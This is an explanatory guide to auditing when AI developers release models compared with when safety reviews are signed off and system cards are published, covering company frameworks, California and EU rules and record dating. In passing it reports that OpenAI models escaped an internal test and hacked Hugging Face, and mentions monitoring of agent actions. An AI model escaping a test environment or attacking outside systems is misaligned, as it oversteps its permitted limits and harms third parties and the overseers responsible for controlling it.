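# Checking AI Model Release Dates Against Safety Review and System Card Dates

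## Why the order of review, release and publication matters

Companies that develop large AI models commonly test a new model for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, before releasing it to the public. Several of the leading developers also publish a report on those tests, which many of them call a system card. When a company claims that it reviewed a model before releasing it, someone with the right records can check the claim by comparing when the review finished, when outsiders could first use the model, and when the system card appeared. This takes much less work than repeating the tests and doesn't require judging their quality.

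Suppose a developer releases a new model to paying customers on Monday 2 March, and its safety committee records its approval on Thursday 5 March. The system card, published on 16 March, says that the company completed its safety review before release. The company's own records contradict that sentence. This matters because for three days customers used a model that nobody with the authority to approve it had approved on record. But the dates don't show that the model was dangerous or that whoever wrote the sentence lied. The tests may have finished in February with no alarming results, and the committee may have agreed to the release on the Friday before it and not recorded the decision until Thursday. A journalist outside the company would see only the dates 2 March and 16 March, so she could conclude that the card was two weeks late but nothing about the review.

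### The three dates

The release date is when people outside the developer can first use a given version of a model, even if the announcement gives a different date. The name a company announces may not identify a single version. A snapshot is a fixed version with its own identifier, while an alias is a name that the developer can point to a different snapshot over time, possibly without telling anyone. The release date is often earlier than the announced date because a staged rollout gives selected testers or customers access first. It can also be later, if people get access over the week following the announcement.

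The review completion date is when someone with the authority to make the last required safety decision on that version recorded that decision. A company may give a date that is too early if it uses the end of testing, when a committee and an executive still had to approve the results, or too late if a spokesperson treats the launch as the end of the review. A sign-off (a recorded decision that a model may be released) may also apply to an earlier snapshot that the developer then trained further. The file then contains a valid approval with an early date, but the review of the version that customers received never finished.

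The publication date is when the system card for that version became publicly readable. The date printed on the first page may instead be the date of the draft or of the product launch, with the file going online days later. Occasionally the file is at a public address before the announcement links to it. A company can also put a new date on an old card or keep the old date on a revised one.

### What the review and the system card contain

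OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which commits the company to checking its models for the risk of severe harm, provides an example of a safety review. The review begins with automated tests of a model's capabilities in three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research. Staff decide in advance which scores would suggest that a model has reached a dangerous level. They also aim to test a variant that almost never refuses, to learn what a determined attacker could get out of the model. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of OpenAI leaders, which can decide whether the model has crossed a threshold or ask for deeper work, such as expert attempts at misuse or a laboratory study.

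Staff next test the safeguards, if the model needs them. They list the ways severe harm could occur, match each to a safeguard, and report how well the safeguard works and how much risk remains. The advisory group can then recommend release, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose other conditions. OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the process. The review completion date is therefore the date of leadership's decision, not of the group's recommendation. OpenAI also committed to documenting the reports the group receives and the group's decision and reasoning, so dated records of at least that step should exist.

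These rules have been changing. OpenAI (2026) still called the framework the foundation of its approach in May 2026, when it published a separate document on its new legal duties in California and the European Union. In August, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company was rewriting the framework after a model called Astra came near a critical threshold for cyberattacks. In November, *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, 2026) described three stages (research, internal use and external use), with a safety review before a model advances from one to the next. One model can therefore have several review completion dates, and the release date should be compared with the date of the review that cleared the model for external use. Under the November post, the advisory group "may" look at these determinations, whereas under the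 2025 text it received every covered model's test results. An auditor who finds no record from the group needs to know which rules applied at the time before treating the missing record as a violation.

A system card is a developer's public report on a model's safety tests and safeguards. It grew out of the model card, which documents a single machine-learning model and which *Blueprints of Trust* (2025) traces to a 2018 proposal. Meta later argued that documentation should cover the whole system, because risk arises from the data, the model and the product together. Companies now use the two names loosely, so for comparing dates, a model card counts as a system card if it reports the safety tests.

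The contents of system cards vary a lot. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) say that developers often leave out basic details of method, and they propose 28 criteria for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities. Two of the criteria bear directly on dates. They call for the developer to name the exact model version it tested and to state how long its staff had to interpret the results before release. A card that met both would show outsiders part of the review's timing, but not the date of the sign-off. In 2025, OpenAI promised to publish the scope of testing, the results and its reasoning for major releases, but the passage containing the promise sets no deadline.

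### A rule on paper and a rule in use

Auditors use the word "control" for a rule or procedure meant to stop something going wrong. Here the control is "no release without a sign-off". The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) paper *Deficiencies in Design, Implementation, or Operating Effectiveness* has auditors assess a control's design, implementation and operation separately. The design is sound if the rule would prevent an unreviewed release whenever people followed it, so a policy that never names who can approve a release fails the design test. The control is implemented if the company has put the rule into effect so that, for instance, the engineers who open a model to customers know they need a sign-off. To judge operation, GAO looks at whether staff applied the control at the relevant times, how consistently they applied it, and who applied it. A release rule has to be applied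 before customers get access, so a sign-off on 5 March for a model that opened on 2 March fails on timing alone, however careful the committee was.

A company's controls can be well designed and still fail in practice for years. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Equifax, the credit-reporting company. In 2017 Equifax had risk registers and incident policies on file, but it left known software flaws unpatched and attackers exploited them. The paper lists a release without the required safety sign-offs among the events that call for an unscheduled audit.

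PCAOB's *AS 2201*, the standard that US auditors follow when they examine a public company's financial controls, ranks four ways to test whether a control operated, from weakest to strongest: asking staff, watching them work, inspecting documents, and performing the control again. Asking alone is never enough. Watching and repeating are of little use for checking whether a release rule was followed in the past, because nobody can go back and watch a committee meeting, and rerunning the tests today shows what the model can do, not what the committee knew when it voted. An auditor therefore has to rely mainly on documents, and their dates are the evidence about the order of events.

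PCAOB adds that auditors generally need less evidence to conclude that a control is failing than to conclude that it works. In a comparison of dates, one reliable sign-off dated after the release shows that the rule failed on that occasion. Forty sign-offs in the right order are much weaker evidence that the review works, because a committee can approve on time without having read anything. The standard also allows a control to count as effective despite an occasional deviation, so one late sign-off in forty doesn't by itself prove that the process is ineffective.

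### Four findings that are easy to confuse

The table keeps the release date of the invented case and changes the other dates.

| Finding | Customers get access | Sign-off made | Date written on the sign-off | System card readable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release before review | 2 March | not by 2 March, perhaps never | any, or none | any date |
| Retroactive approval | 2 March | 5 March | 5 March | any date |
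| Backdating | 2 March | 5 March | 27 February | any date |
| Late publication after a timely review | 2 March | 27 February | 27 February | 16 March |

Release before review means that people outside the company had the model before the required decision was made. Retroactive approval means that the company then signed off after the release and recorded the true date. The control still failed, but anyone with access to the record can see that it did and ask why.

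Backdating is much more serious, because it makes a model released before its review look as if it was reviewed first. Proving it requires both the date on the record and independent evidence of when the record was created. A secretary who types up the minutes of a Friday meeting the following Thursday has not backdated them if they show both dates.

If a company reviews a model on time but publishes the results late, the delay doesn't affect the release decision, but it does put people outside the company at a disadvantage. McCaslin and colleagues argue that published test results give governments and other third parties the evidence they need to avoid being too cautious or not cautious enough. In the example, those people have to guess for two weeks. The company may owe the public an apology for the delay even if it reviewed the model properly.

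### Why a review after release is worth so little

A safety review is meant to inform the decision about whether to release a model. Before release, the advisory group in OpenAI's process can ask for another month of testing, which only delays the launch. If it asks after release, the company must either take the product away from paying customers or leave it in use during the tests. The reviewers know this, and they also know that a negative finding will embarrass colleagues who have already gone ahead. For a related reason, the European Union's code of practice for AI developers has companies set their limits of acceptable risk in advance. CSET (2025), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, explains that this prevents a company from shifting its tolerance just as a release decision comes up. A company that reviews a model after releasing it may be tempted to do just that. Commercial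 pressure is already heavy before release, and McCaslin and colleagues note that evaluators often work under intense time pressure.

A review completed after release is more useful if the developer runs the model on its own servers, because it can still restrict access, add monitoring or withdraw the model in response. If the developer has published the weights (the files of numbers that make up the trained model), anyone may have copied them, and the developer cannot recall those copies.

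Some safety work can only happen after release. OpenAI treats any single round of capability testing as a lower bound on what users may eventually get out of a model, and commits to revisiting its safeguards if they don't work as expected. This is a good reason to review a model again after release, but it doesn't justify skipping the review beforehand.

### Who can see which date

Internal auditors are best placed to compare the review, release and publication dates. They work for the company but report to its board rather than to the teams they check, and their role gives them, at least on paper, unrestricted access. Gomez and colleagues list the unredacted minutes of board and risk committees among the evidence such auditors would need, along with a technical check that the model in production is the one the evaluators tested. With these, an auditor can see all three dates and confirm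 that they refer to the same model snapshot. However, Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that audit work at AI developers yet covers whether a company follows its own safety framework, so a given company may have no auditor able to make this comparison.

Anyone can see the release date and the publication date, but external auditors and assessors can see the review completion date only if the company shows it to them. In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organisations. The access it promised them, as quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, covers model checkpoints, source code, evaluation data, monitoring systems, technical documentation and talks with researchers. The list is broad but does not include committee minutes or sign-offs.

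Publication terms can also limit what assessors report. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), reproduces the terms announced by Apollo Research, one of the four. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though it may disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm. Under those terms, an assessor who heard from an employee that a sign-off came late could not publish that without OpenAI's confirmation or independent evidence.

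Regulators can see when a review was completed if the law lets them demand company records, or if they go to court, as California did when it sued OpenAI the same month. They may have far more information than the public. The European code requires a developer to write a report justifying why it judged a model's risks acceptable, but CSET points out that the developer has to publish only a summary, and only under limited conditions.

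Journalists and watchdog groups can usually establish the release and publication dates from public evidence. They learn when the review was completed if the company volunteers the date, a court or regulator makes it public, or an employee tells them. Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI's employees could request a summary of the test results and of the advisory group's recommendation, so people outside the committee might also know. Without such a source, outsiders can't tell from a late system card whether the review finished in February or never took place. The journalist in the March example can safely write that the card came two weeks after the model, but she needs someone who has seen the sign-off before she can write that the review was also late.

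## What must happen before a release, and what counts as one

In the March example, the two-week wait for the system card may have broken a rule, depending on which rules apply to the company. California law requires a public report by the time the developer releases the model. The European Union's code of practice requires a finished risk assessment by then, plus a report that goes to a regulator and may never become public. A company's own promise can be stricter than either or have no deadline. The rules also define "release" differently, so a system card can be late under one rule but not another.

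### California's deadline for publishing

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). The act's text, in the legal archive AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), covers developers of frontier models, which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning. These developers must publish a transparency report on their websites "before, or concurrently with" deploying a new frontier model or a substantially changed version of an existing one.

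The report must give the model's release date and product information such as the languages it supports and its intended uses. Large developers, whose revenue including affiliates exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year, must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk and the results, and state the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. A system card or model card that contains all this information counts as the report.

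The Act doesn't require developers to state when the safety review finished, and it doesn't define "release date". A developer could therefore enter the day of its announcement even if some customers had the model a week earlier, so an auditor should treat the printed date as the company's claim and check it. There is also no grace period. If a model opens at 10 a.m. and the card goes up at 4 p.m., it is arguable whether the company published "concurrently", and records that show only the day won't settle it, though the state seems unlikely to sue over a six-hour gap.

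Under the Act, a developer deploys a model when it makes the model available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. Access given mainly for developing or evaluating the model doesn't count, so a developer can send a model to an outside laboratory for safety testing weeks before it publishes anything. The definition has no minimum number of users and no reference to payment or an announcement. On a plain reading, the deadline is therefore the moment the first customer can use the model for ordinary work.

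SB 53 can make sign-off before a release legally binding, though no clause directly forbids a release without it. A large developer must write, publish and comply with a safety framework, which must describe how the company reviews its risk assessments and safeguards as part of the decision to deploy a model. If the framework requires leadership to approve every model before launch, a launch without that approval breaks state law as well as company policy. The weakness is that the company writes this rule and can change it. It has 30 days to publish a material change, with a justification, so the public copy may be up to a month out of date. An auditor needs the version that applied on the release date.

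Internal use doesn't count as deployment, so it doesn't require a transparency report. The framework must still cover it, because the clause on reviewing risks before deployment also applies to a decision to use a model extensively inside the company. Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of risk from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they propose. These summaries are exempt from public-records requests. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, lawmakers removed the assessments from the public disclosure requirements when they amended the bill.

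The same round of amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million per violation. Only large developers face it, and only the state's Attorney General can sue for it. For a company just over the revenue threshold, $1 million is about 0.2% of a year's revenue, and for the biggest developers it is a far smaller share. The penalty applies to a missing or non-compliant report and to a company's failure to follow its own framework, which a watchdog group accused OpenAI of with GPT-5.3-Codex. It also applies to materially false or misleading statements about compliance with the framework. The March example's claim that the company completed its safety review before release could be such a statement, unless whoever made it acted in good faith and had reasonable grounds.

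The state could learn of a late sign-off from an employee. Under SB 53, staff responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents may report a violation to the Attorney General, and the company may not retaliate. But these reports are exempt from public-records requests, so a journalist couldn't get the sign-off date from the state.

### What changed in California in 2026

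SB 53's deadline for the transparency report appears not to have changed in 2026, although California passed many AI laws that year. National Law Review's *California Closes 2026 Legislative Session With Sweeping New Privacy and AI Laws* (2026) reports that Governor Gavin Newsom had signed 22 major privacy and AI bills by the end of September. One of them, SB 1000, is easy to mistake for an amendment to SB 53, but it changed the similarly named California AI Transparency Act. National Law Review's *California Enacts AI Spokespeople, Chatbots and Content Disclosures Laws* (2026) explains that this act is about marking images, video and audio that AI systems create. Two others, SB 813 and AB 1405, set up a framework for independent audits of AI systems and a state registry of auditors, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. These two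 laws may eventually supply people qualified to check a company's dates.

Pressure to amend SB 53 came after OpenAI models broke out of an internal test in July and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports the state's position that the attack fell below the law's threshold for reporting an incident. In August OpenAI asked California to extend the law to models still in training or evaluation (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*). In September Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend changes, including independent verification of companies' safety frameworks (Jefferson Public Radio, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic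 releases* reports that the resulting November recommendations include mandatory testing by independent auditors, whom the state would license.

None of this was law by the start of December. Any bill still pending on 30 November died with the old legislative session, as the legislative expert Chris Micheli explains in KALW's *Newsom raises possibility of calling special legislative session for wildfire liability* (2026). The new proposals, including one to mandate safety evaluations, were only drafts when CalMatters' *Newsom plans executive order to fast-track AI safety laws* (2026) appeared on 2 December. If lawmakers require independent verification of the frameworks, the verifiers will need to see sign-offs, because they can't tell whether a company followed an approval rule without knowing when it gave approval. The law may have changed by 2027, so anyone checking a release from then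 on will need to look it up again.

### Europe's deadline for assessing and reporting

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is the part of the EU's code of practice that covers the most advanced models. Signing it is voluntary, but signatories use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which is binding. They agree to complete a full risk assessment at least before placing a model on the market, and to go ahead only if they determine that the risks are acceptable. This is much closer to a rule of "no release without a review" than the publication clause in SB 53 is.

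The company records its assessment in a Model Report. Under Measure 7.7 of the code, it must give the EU's AI Office, the regulator for these models, access to that report by the time it places the model on the market. It can take up to 15 business days longer if the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith and it sends an interim report without delay. The interim report has to justify the company's view that the risks are acceptable and describe how it decided to proceed, which the company can't do until it has made that decision. The extension therefore doesn't give the company more time for the assessment, only for completing the full report.

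Under Measure 7.6, a company must update the Model Report for a model already on the market if it has reason to believe that something, such as a serious incident or a better testing method, has materially undermined its case for accepting the risks. It should do so within a reasonable time. But if the company deliberately makes a change that requires an update, it must finish both the new assessment and the updated report before it makes the change available. It must also send the AI Office an update at least every six months for its most capable models, with some exceptions, for instance if the model hasn't changed or a more capable one will replace it within a month. Every update includes a changelog with a version number and the date of the change.

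The company then has five business days from a "confirmed" update to give the AI Office access. The code's glossary defines a report as confirmed once it has the approvals required by the company's own procedures. This definition is useful to an auditor because the five days run from an internal sign-off, and a company that can't produce the date of that sign-off can't show that it met the limit. The definition also means that the AI Office may first see an updated report several days after customers get the new version, even if the company has followed the code.

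The company sends the Model Report to a regulator, the AI Office, and need not make it public. It must publish a summary only if, and as far as, this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and it can leave out sensitive commercial information. If the model qualifies as similarly safe or safer than one that has already been through the process, the company needn't publish a summary. The AI Office can also ask for a record of the key decisions in the company's risk assessment, which would be the natural place to find a review completion date, but journalists have no such right. Neither a missing system card nor one published on launch day therefore shows whether or when the AI Office received the Model Report.

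### Other states and earlier promises

New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois SB 315 introduces independent audits from 2028. Jefferson Public Radio calls the two states' laws similar to California's, while The Next Web describes their requirements as stronger. Neither account of the New York law mentions any right for outsiders to see when a company finished a review, so journalists may not be able to get that date through the law. The Illinois audits are more promising because an auditor checking whether a company followed its own release procedure would have to look at the sign-offs, and would therefore see the date. The auditor might not be free to publish it, however, as the terms that Apollo Research accepted from OpenAI illustrate.

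Before 2025 there were only voluntary commitments. In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, promised the White House that they would test their systems before release, partly with outside experts, and publish reports on significant new models. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They agreed to assess a model's risks before deploying it and to publish safety frameworks in time for the next summit, which France hosted in February 2025. Neither set of commitments included a penalty or a fixed number of days between a release and its report. They remain the right standard for older releases, because SB 53 was not yet law in 2024. The idea from Seoul that a company should write a framework and follow it has lasted better than the commitments themselves. When California's legislature made frameworks compulsory,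 it noted that the major developers had already adopted them voluntarily.

### When access counts as a release

If a model counts as released once anyone outside the developer has access, then giving it to outside safety testers is a release. A review often has to wait for those testers' results, so almost any model tested by outsiders would seem to have been released before its review was complete. To avoid this, an auditor can record each stage of access separately, noting who received access and why, and compare the review date with the date of the earliest stage that the relevant rule covers.

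A closed test by contracted evaluators falls within SB 53's exclusion. A closed test by 50 business customers who use the model in their daily work is harder to exclude, even if the developer collects their feedback. The exclusion depends on the "primary purpose" of the access, and the Act doesn't specify whose purpose that is. The developer might argue that its purpose was to learn how the model performs, while a customer might answer that hers was to draft contracts. Documents from the time would help, such as a test plan with an end date to support the developer's account or an invoice to support the customer's.

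A/B tests raise the same problem on a larger scale. The developer sends a share of its users to a new model, often without telling them, and compares their behaviour with that of everyone else. A company could claim the exclusion because this is evaluation in the ordinary sense of the word, but the users came to get something done. If the exclusion covered A/B tests, a developer could serve an unreviewed model to a tenth of its customers for months. That seems a poor fit with a law meant to inform the public about models in use, so it is safer for a company to publish before the test starts.

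SB 53 defines deploying a model by who gets it and what they can do with it. The definition doesn't include words like "preview", "beta" or "experimental", so a preview open to any paying customer is a deployment. The code of practice uses the AI Act's definitions, under which a company places a model on the market when it first supplies the model in the EU in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not it charges. A free preview can therefore count in Europe too. Labels matter much more where the only rule is a company's own policy, as when Google called its first release of Gemini 2.5 Pro "experimental".

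In a staged rollout, SB 53's deadline falls at the first stage that isn't mainly for development or evaluation. The European code's examples of safety measures include staged access, in which the company starts with vetted users and widens access as its monitoring allows. So a slow rollout may be a sign of care, but it can also produce misleading records. Suppose the committee approved access for 200 vetted users on 27 February and the company opened the model to everyone on 2 March. The auditor will find a sign-off that predates the general release but never covered it. Release dates can also differ by region. If Americans get a model in March and Europeans get it in April, the European deadline falls in April.

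A partner's product may contain the model before the developer's own does. Developers sometimes give partners early access so that both companies can launch on the same day. The partner is a third party, and SB 53 expressly covers combining a model with other software. The law's exclusion is for developing or evaluating the frontier model, and the partner is developing its own product. On that reading, the exclusion doesn't apply, and the deadline came when the partner got access, before either company announced anything.

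Models used only internally have no release date, so a method based on release dates is hard to apply to them. The models that did the damage in the July attack on Hugging Face, for example, were still being tested internally, so there was no launch date to compare with a review date. For such models, an auditor can only ask when the company approved extensive internal use and when that use began. California's current law requires the framework to provide for a review of such use, but outsiders have no public document they can use to check the review's date.

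Unannounced changes behind an alias are hard to catch. SB 53 requires a new transparency report for a new snapshot only if it is a "substantially modified version", and each large developer's framework explains how the company decides what is substantial, so two companies could make the same change and only one would have to publish a report. The European code is more specific. Its examples of changes that require an updated report include further training, access to additional tools and more computing power for each answer. The last two can change what a model can do without changing its weights, so an auditor who compares only snapshot identifiers would miss them. For each snapshot behind an alias, the company should be able to produce either a review or a dated decision that the change didn't need one.

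### One late card under three rules

In the March example, paying users got the model on Monday 2 March and the system card appeared on Monday 16 March, ten business days later. Suppose the developer counts as large under SB 53, has signed the European code, and made the model available in the United States and Europe on the same day.

Under SB 53 the transparency report was due by the time the first paying user had access on 2 March. A general opening to paying users could not plausibly count as mainly a test. If the system card was the company's only report, it was two weeks late, and the company faces a penalty of up to $1 million. But the law allows a system card to serve as the report without requiring it, so the company could have posted a short, separate page on 2 March with the release date, the risk summaries and the other required items, and published the card later. A journalist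 should look for such a page, including in web archives, before writing that the company broke the law.

The European result depends on the public card only if the company gave the AI Office its Model Report by publishing it, which the code allows. In that case 16 March may be acceptable. The company had fifteen business days from the launch, until Monday 23 March, if it sent an interim report without delay and the AI Office accepted that it was acting in good faith. If the company sent the full Model Report privately on 2 March, it met the deadline and could have published the card in June. Either way, the company had to complete its assessment and find the risks acceptable before the launch. If it made that decision only on 5 March, it broke its commitment under the code, even if the AI Office received every document on time.

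Whether the company broke its own promise depends on the exact wording. If it promised a system card "at launch", it missed that deadline by two weeks. If it promised to publish its test results but gave no date, as OpenAI did in 2025, there was no deadline to miss. If it promised to finish its safety review before release, the card's date is irrelevant, and the company kept its promise if the sign-off came on 27 February but broke it if the sign-off came on 5 March. Breaking a promise in the company's published framework can bring a penalty under SB 53, whereas breaking one made in a launch-day interview may only lose the company some trust.

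## Company records that show when a review was finished

Only the company's own records can show whether the sign-off in the March example came on 27 February or 5 March. Before asking for these records, an auditor needs to know whose decision counts as the sign-off, which differs among OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

### Who decides, and what record they should leave

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework still appears to apply. The company announced a rewrite in August 2026, but *Path to Astra*, its 1 September post about the Astra model, still used the existing framework. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, decides on the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations. OpenAI says that person can also decide without the group's participation, so the group can't block a release by stalling. The board can reverse a decision afterwards.

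A complete file would contain the report on the model's capabilities, a report on its safeguards if it needs them, the group's recommendation, and leadership's decision. OpenAI's promise to document the process covers all of these except leadership's decision, which sets the review completion date. An auditor may therefore find a thorough file on the recommendation but only a brief email for the approval. If the chief executive delegated the decision, the auditor also needs a record of the delegation made before the sign-off.

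OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the May 2026 document on the company's legal duties, describes another record: a written justification of why OpenAI considers a model's risks acceptable, including the foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning would no longer hold. If staff wrote this justification a week after leadership approved the model, leadership approved it without seeing the justification. The framework also makes the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary responsible for overseeing these risks for EU purposes, so that board's minutes are worth requesting for a European release.

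Some dated safety decisions are not sign-offs. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it had concluded "last night" that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra. By 1 September it had decided that Astra did meet the critical threshold. Companies rarely publish such precise dates, but both decisions were about what the model could do. Someone still had to decide whether the safeguards were good enough for a release, so 6 August can't be the date Astra's review finished. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from late September, OpenAI argued for requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, and it was still working on the rules. Such documents would give auditors more dates from early in a model's life, but they would not show when the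 model was approved for release.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, gives its Responsible Scaling Officer the job of approving "relevant model development or deployment decisions" based on the company's risk assessments. It doesn't specify what form that approval should take. It gives much more detail about the Risk Report, which the chief executive and the officer approve and then share with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company. The board and the trust must also approve the report if the case for going ahead relies heavily on Anthropic's models adding little to the risk from other developers' models.

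To confirm the sign-off on a model, the auditor should ask for the officer's approval of the specific snapshot, not the approval of a Risk Report. Anthropic publishes Risk Reports every three to six months, not with each release, and each report covers the company's models as of a date up to 30 days before publication. For example, a report published on 30 September that describes the position on 1 September need not cover a model released on 15 September, so the approval for that model has to be somewhere else. If the model is significantly more capable than its predecessors, Anthropic must publish a separate analysis of its risks, but that analysis isn't a sign-off either. Anthropic also commissions an outside review of its procedures roughly once a year, and that reviewer could ask for the officer's approval for each release.

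Google's account is the vaguest of the three. Its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) states that the model reached none of the capability levels that would call for heightened safeguards, and that "we deemed Gemini 3 Pro was acceptable for deployment". That passage doesn't name the person or committee that made the decision, or give its date. The February 2025 version of Google's framework named several internal councils that could approve its response to a model near a threshold, but Google assessed Gemini 3 Pro under the next version, from September 2025. An auditor would have to ask which body approved this release and request its minutes.

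### Which records are hardest to alter

Besides the sign-off, a release leaves records in many systems. The table ranks seven kinds of record by how many people or systems would have to be involved to change a date unnoticed, with the hardest to alter first. The ranking assumes an ordinary set-up, in which engineers can't edit their own logs. If they can, those logs belong at the bottom.

| Record | How hard it is to alter | What its date can show |
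|---|---|---|
| Electronic signature through an outside service | The service keeps its own log of who signed what | When a named person signed a particular file |
| Production deployment and feature-flag logs | Software writes them, often with copies in separate storage | When users got access |
| Emails | Copies sit in several mailboxes and in backups, sometimes outside the company | When someone sent or reported a decision |
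| Evaluation run logs | Software writes them and bills for computing time can confirm them, but the research team may control the storage | When tests ran, and on which snapshot |
| Model registry entries | Software creates them, but administrators can often edit them | When a snapshot received its identifier |
| Ticket histories | The system logs each change, but people type in many of the dates and administrators may be able to delete tickets | When someone marked a release as approved |
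| Committee minutes | One person can retype the document | When the committee met, according to the writer |

A feature flag is a switch that makes a function available to chosen users without a software update. A model registry is a company's catalogue of its model snapshots. A ticket is an entry in the system staff use to track tasks.

The records that are hardest to alter often don't contain the decision. A deployment log can show to the second when customers got access, but the committee's vote and reasons are usually in the minutes. An auditor has to take the content from the minutes and check their date against other records. If the minutes put the approval on 27 February, there should be a calendar invitation for that day and probably an email telling the engineers to go ahead. A date is also harder to change later if many people have copies of the document. Anthropic gives unredacted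 Risk Reports to at least 200 employees, so anyone who wanted to change the date on one would have to alter or remove their copies too.

The best arrangement prevents a release until the review's completion is on record. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room*, a Russian-language news report, describes a similar system that OpenAI now uses for research. Each research task has its own identifier, and the software running the model must get permission from Control Room before it returns an answer. Any task in which the model acts as an agent needs an approved safety justification. If Control Room itself fails, frontier research models stop answering until it is restored. A company could connect its release switch to its sign-offs in the same way. Customers then couldn't access a model without a valid sign-off, and the permission log would show the order of events. An auditor would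 still need to check who can override the system.

Storage that nobody can edit would also help. OpenAI lists an uneditable log of everything an AI agent does as one possible safeguard against misbehaving models. A company could probably keep its records of human approvals in the same kind of storage.

### The date on a record and the date the system created it

Someone types the date at the top of the minutes, and the computer separately stores the date it created the file. The stored date is evidence that doesn't depend on what the writer claims, although it can be wrong too.

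In the March example, suppose the minutes are dated 27 February but the system created the file on 5 March. These dates are equally consistent with a backdated approval and with an honest secretary who typed up her notes late. Her handwritten notes, or a message she sent after the meeting, could settle it. Even if the system created the file on 27 February, that wouldn't prove the approval was given by then, because someone could have added the word "approved" a week later. The version history is better evidence than the creation date because it shows when each passage was added.

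System dates can also mislead for technical reasons. Moving files to a new server may give them all a new creation date, which makes an old approval look recent. If a secretary writes each month's minutes over the previous month's file, the creation date will be earlier than the meeting.

Records that use different time zones can show two events in the wrong order. ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks changes to companies' web pages, lists a new version of OpenAI's Safety Standards page at 00:06 on 19 August in UTC, the international reference time. In San Francisco it was still 5:06 p.m. on 18 August. Logs often use UTC while meeting minutes use local time, so an auditor should convert everything to one time zone and keep the time of day as well as the date. If a company approved and released a model on the same day, the auditor needs those times to check that approval came first.

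### When the completion date is unclear

Even with good records, the auditor may not know which entry marks the end of the review, for example when approval is conditional. Suppose leadership approves a model on 27 February, provided that a new filter passes its test, and the filter passes on 4 March. The approval takes effect only once the company has met the condition, so **the review completion date is the date on which someone with authority recorded that the company had met the last condition for release**. Some conditions, such as a requirement to monitor the model, apply only once customers are using it. The original approval date then stands, and the auditor checks the logs to confirm that monitoring was on when the first customer began using the model, which is often easy. According to Constantin, for instance, OpenAI has applied its new monitoring to all of Astra's tool use since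 7 August 2026, and an auditor should be able to confirm a claim like that from the system's own logs.

Committees also approve models while leaving tasks open, which might include correcting a chart in the system card or repeating a failed test on biological weapons. An open task delays the completion date only if the approval or the company's framework required staff to finish it before release. If the records don't make clear whether it was required, and staff finished it after release, the auditor should list the release as an exception because nobody can show that the review was finished first. Otherwise a company could avoid having any review counted as late by calling the unfinished parts "follow-up".

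**When a decision is made orally, the completion date is the date of the earliest reliable record that someone entitled to make the decision had made it.** The record need not be a formal document. If the chief executive approved the release in a meeting on 27 February and wrote "approved, go ahead" in a staff chat an hour later, the date is 27 February. If the first written trace is a memo from 5 March, the date is 5 March, and the auditor notes separately that the participants remember an earlier decision. The auditor does not rely on their memories because their conduct is in question, though this may seem harsh on a company that did decide in time.

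The approval may also apply to an earlier snapshot than the one customers received. Google's report on Gemini 3 Pro is unusually open about this. Google ran its full set of tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks on "a similar earlier version", and outside testers also worked with an earlier version. Google then compared general capabilities, found no material change, and ran limited extra tests on the final version as a precaution. It concluded that the results did not justify repeating the full assessment.

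This seems sensible, since a developer that restarted every test after each small adjustment might never finish. But someone has to decide that the two versions are similar enough. **An approval counts only for the snapshot it names, unless someone with authority recorded that it also covers the later one.** In that case, the completion date is the date of that decision. At OpenAI, a small update may need only a ruling that the framework doesn't require a new review. OpenAI ordinarily requires no further safety measures for a model that it fine-tunes from one below its "High" capability threshold, and the Safety Advisory Group settles unclear cases. The auditor should look for that ruling and check that it identifies the snapshot and is dated before the release.

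### What ordinary IT audits already test

IT auditors have long tested a very similar rule, that nobody may put a software change into use without approval. They start with a list of all changes taken from the production system itself rather than from the approval tickets, because an unapproved change might not have a ticket. After checking that the list is complete, they pick a sample, often a few dozen, and look for the ticket for each change. They then check that someone tested the change, that an authorised person approved it before it went live, and that no single engineer wrote, approved and installed it.

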